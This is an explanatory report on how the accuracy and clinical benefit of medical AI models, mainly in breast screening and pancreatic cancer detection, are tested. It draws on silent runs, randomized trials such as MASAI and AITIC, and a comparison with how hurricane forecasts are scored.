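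Kelly and colleagues suggest collecting 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each group of women in which a hospital wants to check accuracy. They estimate that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which looks too low, because 150 cancers would take about 20,000 examinations at the rate in their own archive. A typical silent run collects fewer cancers than they suggest. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), Mia ran silently for eight months in South Birmingham, and the human readers' recalls in that time led to 78 cancer diagnoses.

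#### Why the same cases cannot prove superiority

Suppose a hospital has 20 cancers and sets the model's threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. This choice guarantees 100% sensitivity on those cases. The next cancer is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below all the others. The hospital can therefore expect a sensitivity of about 95% on new patients, even if nothing else has changed.

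If evaluators could reset the threshold whenever the model fell behind and still count the earlier cases, the model could hardly fail.

The Grampian researchers tested the new thresholds only on mammograms that had not been used to set them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the Google study, likewise excluded every woman whose mammograms had helped to set the threshold. In a silent run, only cases that arrive after the last threshold reset should count toward a claim of superiority.

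### Hurricane forecasts, where answers arrive in days

Hurricane forecasting is close to a permanent public test of this kind, although forecasters do use the models' output. Every six hours while a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts its position and wind speed at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. Five days later, all eight forecasts can be compared with what happened. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in the center's *Forecast Verification Report*. After the season, the center reconstructs each storm's path and strength from all the available evidence. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the reconstructed one.

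Because some storms are easier to predict than others, the center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple program that uses only the storm's recent behavior and that of past storms, with no data on the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's average error at 48 hours was 53 nautical miles and its skill was 72%, which implies a baseline error of about 190 nautical miles.

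The center compares its forecasts with those of computer models only for times for which all of them made a forecast. The table shows how Google DeepMind's AI model did. The 2026 figures come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which reports calculations by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center.

| Season | Track | Wind speed |
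|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better up to 72 hours ahead | Center better at 12 and 96 hours, about level otherwise |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Center among the best throughout; DeepMind the best single model only up to 48 hours |
| 2026 to September 6, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind better, with errors up to 30% lower at five days | About level |

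Weather agencies' older models are also improving, so it helps to know the practical size of the gain. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Nature* that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in its daily work in June 2025. Its forecasters could therefore take DeepMind's output into account, so these comparisons do not test AI against unaided humans. A season also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because errors on the same storm tend to be correlated. The center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. The 2026 lead probably comes mostly from Pacific storms, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026)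 describes a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific.

Even so, the model has now kept its lead in track forecasts across two seasons and different oceans, on storms that nobody could have selected in advance.

#### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in past weather too subtle for a person to extract. They resemble REDMOD in that respect. Forecasters can still judge DeepMind's model on its record without recognizing the patterns it used, because they soon learn whether each forecast was right.

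Researchers can also observe a hurricane's path whatever anyone predicted, so they avoid the problem of selective labels and can score the model and the experts against the same observations.

Public scoring also exposes failures. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting storm strength. Forecasters could therefore use it for track and ignore it for strength. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the error in wind speed to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. The outcomes of those storms were already known, so the real test is how well the corrected model predicts new ones.

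A model can score well on average and still lack something users need, such as consistency from one forecast to the next. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, had much lower track errors than the center's, but they jumped around between runs while the center moved its forecast steadily east. Franklin thought the center had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a forecast that does not reverse itself every six hours, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one. It measures consistency separately in its verification report, so users can weigh it against accuracy.

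### When to repeat the run

A silent run tests one version of a model on particular equipment and patients. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

A new version of the model may score the same scans higher or lower, so the old threshold may not suit it. A hospital can run both versions on the same cases and examine the ones where they disagree. Stored cases are enough for a first check, but they cannot show how the new version handles current patients.

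**New equipment** includes software upgrades on existing machines, as Grampian discovered. GEMINI's researchers paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study, which a hospital cannot do indefinitely. The vendor had advised recalibrating Mia before the study began, but the team lacked the time and approvals. Mia then flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the archive study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that ordinary variation or an earlier change to the machines' software could explain the increase. Mia had also changed from version 2 to version 3.

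Both the prevalence and the kinds of disease can differ in a new population. For example, a program that extends screening to younger women should check sensitivity in that group separately, because the model could miss cancers even when its recall rate is normal.

A hospital can continue after some changes without years of follow-up. A shift in scores usually shows up within weeks, and adjusting the threshold may correct it. Kelly and colleagues think that a larger change in how machines produce images may require retraining the model. The retrained model is in effect a new one, so its accuracy has to be measured again. Forecasters can build up a new record for an upgraded hurricane model in one season, but a cancer model may be replaced before anyone knows how many cancers its predecessor missed.

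Regulators have tried to accommodate regular updates. Kelly and colleagues mention predetermined change control plans, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for AI medical devices. A developer submits with the device a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

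Such a plan could include a rule for resetting thresholds at each hospital, which would be safer than improvising a rule after recalls have doubled. But the plan governs only what the AI's developer does. In Grampian, the recall rate tripled because another company had upgraded the X-ray machines, although the developer had changed nothing. A hospital therefore needs to know about such upgrades in advance and watch the model's scores closely after each one.

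## Testing whether decisions improve when the model is used

A silent run measures a model's accuracy on new patients, but patients can benefit only when somebody acts on the model's answers. Doctors may overrule the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Some flags prompt no action because nobody has decided which test should come next. To find out how much patients benefit from a model's accuracy, researchers have to study the decisions doctors make with it.

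### Correct flags that doctors overrule

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's AI found more cancers on archived mammograms than the first reader did. The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether this advantage remains after arbitration. The researchers started with archived mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centers and could use 45,602 of them. They compared the usual two human readers with the first reader and the AI. Twenty-two experts, working in pairs, made the 8,732 arbitration decisions required by the two arrangements.

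Follow-up lasted 39 months, so the 723 cancers include many that the original readers had not found. The table shows how many cancers at least one member of each pair flagged, and how many of those the arbitrators decided to recall.

| Cancers | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
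| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the human and AI together had flagged 70 more cancers than the two humans. After arbitration they were only nine ahead, so nearly all of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier had disappeared. The human and AI had a final sensitivity of 49.2% and specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the two humans, so the AI arrangement passed its non-inferiority tests.

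The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, the next screening found 52, and the other 28 were interval cancers.

The arbitrators were usually right to overrule the AI. They dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, and 96% of the flags they overruled were false. Accepting all of those flags would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. The researchers knew the tumor's location in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place.

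Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. Google's AI does not use earlier mammograms, so an arbitrator who saw that a marked spot had not changed had a reason to dismiss it. The AI also drew boxes without showing its confidence, so arbitrators could not tell a strong flag from a marginal one. The researchers suggest displaying the confidence, or skipping arbitration for women with the highest scores and recalling them directly.

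Arbitration uses some of the time that the AI saves. Replacing the second reader with the AI cut readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not handle. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the center that arbitrates every recall. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first center and 44% at the second.

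Doctors can also improve with a model's help without improving at what the model does best. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a dangerous bowel obstruction in young children, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. Ultrasound detects it reliably, but many hospitals cannot offer ultrasound around the clock, so doctors often start with an X-ray. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, read X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the obstruction. Six months later they read the same X-rays again with the model's score and a heat map.

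| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with the model | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The radiologists seem to have used the model to dismiss their own suspicions but not to form new ones. Most of the rise in specificity came from one first-year trainee, whose specificity rose from 55.0% to 92.7%, and six more months of training may explain part of that. Lee and colleagues report that the radiologists' overall AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.79, but none of the three scored above 0.73 with the model.

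Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. If the X-ray determines who gets an ultrasound, relying on the model alone would send 40 of the 49 children with the obstruction and 20 of the 109 without it. Radiologists using the model would send about 23 of the children with the obstruction and 8 of those without it. Compared with the model alone, they would spare about 12 children a harmless test but miss about 17 more obstructions, which can kill if untreated. These numbers are rough because there were only three readers and 49 children with the obstruction, but the gap in sensitivity is too wide to be due to chance.

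Radiologists using AI did much better than AI alone on emergency brain scans. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) examined 3,409 CT scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, including 1,101 that showed bleeding in the skull. Three commercial AI programs had analyzed the scans, and radiologists could see the results before writing their reports.

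| | Missed bleeds (of 1,101) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 293 |
| Radiologists with access to AI | 12 | 4 |

The radiologists reported no bleeding on 305 scans that the AI had flagged, and they were right about 293 (96%), the same share as the arbitrators in London. The other 12 were the only bleeds they missed. Using the AI was optional, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not know why the radiologists did not act on those 12 flags.

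These results are strong evidence against letting these three programs work unsupervised, but they do not show that the AI helped. No group of radiologists worked without it, so they might have done just as well alone. The experts who decided the correct answers also saw the radiologists' reports and the AI's output, which probably made both look more accurate. An American study did compare radiologists working with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that an AI program for prioritizing brain scans improved neither the radiologists' accuracy nor their reporting times.

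### Following the model when it is wrong

Doctors can also trust a model too much. In a simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainee had put the image in the correct category of suspicion, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A study that measured only how well the trainees read the images would have missed these changes.

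Other readers are more skeptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers followed either a human or an AI first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because its threshold produced more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

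*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of both problems. It also found that some doctors' trust in a model fell sharply after they saw it make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected. A doctor's behavior in the first month may therefore be a poor predictor of their behavior in the second year.

Researchers can record each doctor's answer before and after the model's output appears, then count how often doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse. The average change in accuracy combines both kinds of switch, so a small average gain could hide many changes in both directions. However, asking for a first answer may make doctors more careful, so this method works better as an experiment than as a measurement of ordinary practice.

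### Flags with no next step

Even a correct flag that everyone believes helps only if it leads to a useful action. The Mirai model estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes its use in a clinic serving disadvantaged patients, where women at high risk got faster follow-up. Before starting, the researchers ran Mirai on more than 114,000 archived mammograms to make sure it would not flag more women than the clinic could handle, according to ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis*. Mirai could be useful without finding anything new because the clinic already had the follow-up tests and only had to change who got them first.

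REDMOD's developers have no such established test to bring forward. The options Goenka described to GI & Hepatology News, from closer surveillance to endoscopic ultrasound, differ greatly in cost and risk, and a trial of one would not show whether the others help.

### MASAI and the missing 12%

MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, gives the best evidence so far that AI can be part of good care. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram, sent those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports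 that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist and that the reading workload fell by 44%.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the interval is just below that limit, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

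Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no difference. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

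Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread locally (38 against 48). These results are encouraging, but differences this small could easily be chance. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the trial was too small to compare the types of interval cancer formally.

The rise in sensitivity to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it came from extra cancers found at screening, which may include some overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. If detection had stayed at 5.0 per 1,000 women, the rate without AI, and only interval cancers had fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers considered separately, which is somewhat reassuring.

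A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, so the trial cannot show how the software would do alone. It also cannot separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of giving suspicious mammograms a second reader.

### Leaving scans unread

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and tested letting the AI declare mammograms normal without a radiologist's review. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how researchers in Córdoba had 31,301 women's examinations read in two ways. Two radiologists read every examination without AI, as usual, so no woman had to depend on the AI. Separately, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, labeled those scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and sent the rest to two radiologists who could see its output.

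| | Usual double reading | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |

The AI strategy was superior at finding cancers. But the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5% for the relative increase in recalls, and the actual increase was almost three times that, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mistakenly reports that it passed.

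The failure matters less than it first appears, because the extra recalls found cancer as often as the usual ones. Under both strategies, 13.2% of recalled women had cancer. The extra recalls led to about 190 false alarms and found 30 more cancers, or about six false alarms per cancer. A screening program with room in its clinics might well accept that. But carcinomas in situ rose by 35% and invasive cancers by only 10%, so overdiagnosis could account for part of the gain.

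The AI labeled 19,917 examinations as normal, and the usual double reading found 11 cancers among them, or about one in 1,800. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. The AI strategy raised both cancer detection and recalls for ordinary mammography but left both about the same for tomosynthesis. The overall result averages these two effects, so a program that uses only tomosynthesis should expect the strategy to reduce its workload but detect few additional cancers.

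### Which design supports which claim

AITIC had more than 30,000 participants but could not measure interval cancers, because doctors investigated every woman whom either strategy flagged and treated any cancer they found. When only the AI strategy caught a cancer, nobody can know whether it would have become an interval cancer under usual reading alone. In MASAI, each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two processes, so the interval cancer rates could differ.

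| Design | How it works | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Each person's scan goes through both processes | One process finds more cancers or recalls more people | Cannot separate later health outcomes |
| Randomized by patient | Chance decides which process each person gets | People fare better, or no worse, under one process | Needs many people when outcomes are rare |
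| Stepped by site | Hospitals adopt the model at different dates, in random order | Introducing the model changes a whole hospital's results | Other changes over time can look like effects of the model |

Paired studies need far fewer people because both processes are applied to the same cases. They also let researchers compare many ways of using a model. In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues used the same group of women to model 17 workflows, some of them simulated. But researchers who simulate a workflow have to assume how doctors would have responded to the model, and the London arbitration study shows how much that response can matter.

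If patients are randomized individually and the same radiologists read for both groups, the radiologists may learn from the model to notice a new sign and start finding it in the comparison group too, which makes the model's benefit look smaller. Randomizing whole hospitals avoids this but takes more patients to produce equally strong evidence, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other. If each hospital contributes *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the trial needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many patients. With 1,000 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 11 times as many.

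A stepped trial, in which hospitals adopt the model one after another in random order, loses less statistical power because researchers can also compare each hospital with itself before and after adoption. They have to allow for anything else that changed in the meantime, such as an upgrade to the X-ray machines. The random order lets them do this, since at any date some hospitals are using the model and others are not.

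Without randomization, it is harder to know what caused an improvement. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither program randomized women, so the radiologists, the machines or the women may also have differed between screening with and without AI. Still, both results agree with MASAI's on detection, which makes them more believable, and they show that AI can work at scale.

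### Trials of a signal that no expert can see

In all of these breast screening studies, a radiologist could look at the spot the AI had marked and form an opinion. Researchers testing a model like REDMOD have to decide before the trial what happens when the radiologist looks and finds nothing.

Suppose a share *p* of the model's flags are right. Acting on a right flag brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a wrong one does harm *C*. If doctors cannot tell right flags from wrong ones and act on a share *s* of them, the average gain per flag is:

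*s* × (*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*)

The doctors should act on every flag if the part in parentheses is positive and on none if it is negative. Ignoring half of the flags because they look unconvincing only halves the gain or the loss. In a group where 3% have an undiagnosed cancer, REDMOD's published accuracy implies that about 11% of its flags would be right. Acting on them would be worthwhile if the benefit of finding one cancer early outweighed the harm of about eight false alarms.

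The trial needs a rule for when doctors may override the model's flag. Good reasons would be facts the model did not have or could not use, such as a recent operation on the pancreas, an outline drawn around the wrong organ, or a patient too frail for treatment. "The scan looks normal" should not be a sufficient reason, because the model is meant for scans that look normal. If doctors record each override with its reason, researchers can later check whether the overridden flags were wrong more often than the others.

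The plan must also specify who gets which follow-up test, and when. Among 1,000 people with a 3% risk, REDMOD would flag about 22 of the 30 with cancer and 183 of the 970 without it. If all 205 had an endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample, and one in 100 suffered a serious complication, about two people would be badly harmed. Starting with a harmless scan would harm fewer people but might delay some diagnoses. As with EchoNext, a random sample of unflagged people should also be tested, though with a harmless scan rather than a tissue sample.

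A trial should set a numerical limit on acceptable harm and a date for checking it. MASAI had a planned safety analysis of its first 80,033 participants, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this analysis gave evidence that cancer detection had not declined. A trial of REDMOD might similarly count complications, unnecessary operations and people lost to follow-up for each confirmed cancer, and stop if they exceed an agreed limit.

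Researchers could test the value of the flags directly by running the model on everyone and randomly deciding, for each flagged person, whether to tell the doctors. The two groups would then differ only in whether doctors could respond to the flag. Of 10,000 people with a 3% risk, about 2,050 would be in this comparison, and the trial would not have to follow the rest, whose care the model did not change. Withholding a flag is ethically difficult and defensible only while experts do not know whether acting on it does more good than harm.

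Deaths from the cancer among everyone in each group are a better measure of the result than survival after diagnosis, which earlier detection can lengthen without delaying death. If a cancer will kill someone in 2032 whatever doctors do, finding it in 2029 rather than 2031 increases survival from one year to three. Counting advanced cancers per 1,000 participants gives a result sooner, but it is weaker evidence.

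AI-PACED, the first trial of REDMOD in practice, is much too small to answer these questions. It enrolled its first participant in March 2026 and aims to enroll 100 (registry entry, republished in Syfrah, 2026). Participants are aged 50 to 85, with newly developed diabetes and a high score on ENDPAC, a formula that estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer in such patients. One group has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after six months and after a year, a second has only the blood tests, and a third has neither. Researchers follow everyone's medical records for up to three years.

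The study's four main outcomes all measure feasibility, such as how many people agree to take part and how many complete their three scans. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* gives a more ambitious aim, which is to determine whether this approach finds cancer earlier than waiting for symptoms. But even if all 100 people had scans and 3% developed cancer, REDMOD would have only three cancers to find. The groups are also not randomized, so people who have scans may differ from those who don't. None of the registered outcomes measures how often doctors override a flag.

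A feasibility study is still a sensible first step, since a large trial would fail if most participants skipped their scans. Veeva's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer* lists a study with 8,869 participants, in which everyone in the intervention group with an ENDPAC score above zero has a scan. A trial able to show that REDMOD helps patients would need a similarly simple rule, fixed in advance, for who gets the next test, and probably at least as many participants.

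### Permission to sell and proof of benefit

Hospitals can buy many AI models that no trial has shown to help patients. Regulators decide whether a product is acceptably safe and performs as its maker describes for a stated use. In the United States, a company can often get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. None of this requires evidence that patients live longer or that doctors make better decisions.

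All three programs in the Moscow study had state registration as medical devices and had passed the city's own tests, but one still flagged about a quarter of the scans without bleeding. AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases* describes a search for published evidence on commercial programs of this kind. The search found 19 papers, 15 of which measured diagnostic accuracy. Eleven of the 19 were about a single product, and two products had no papers.

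Clearance also covers a product, while a trial tests one way of using it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software in MASAI as Transpara, which is approved in the United States and Europe, and AITIC used it too. Specificity stayed the same in MASAI, the Swedish trial, where a radiologist read every mammogram, but recalls rose in AITIC, the Spanish trial, where radiologists read about a third. A hospital that uses the same approved product differently, such as with another threshold or with radiologists who ignore most of its marks, cannot count on either result.
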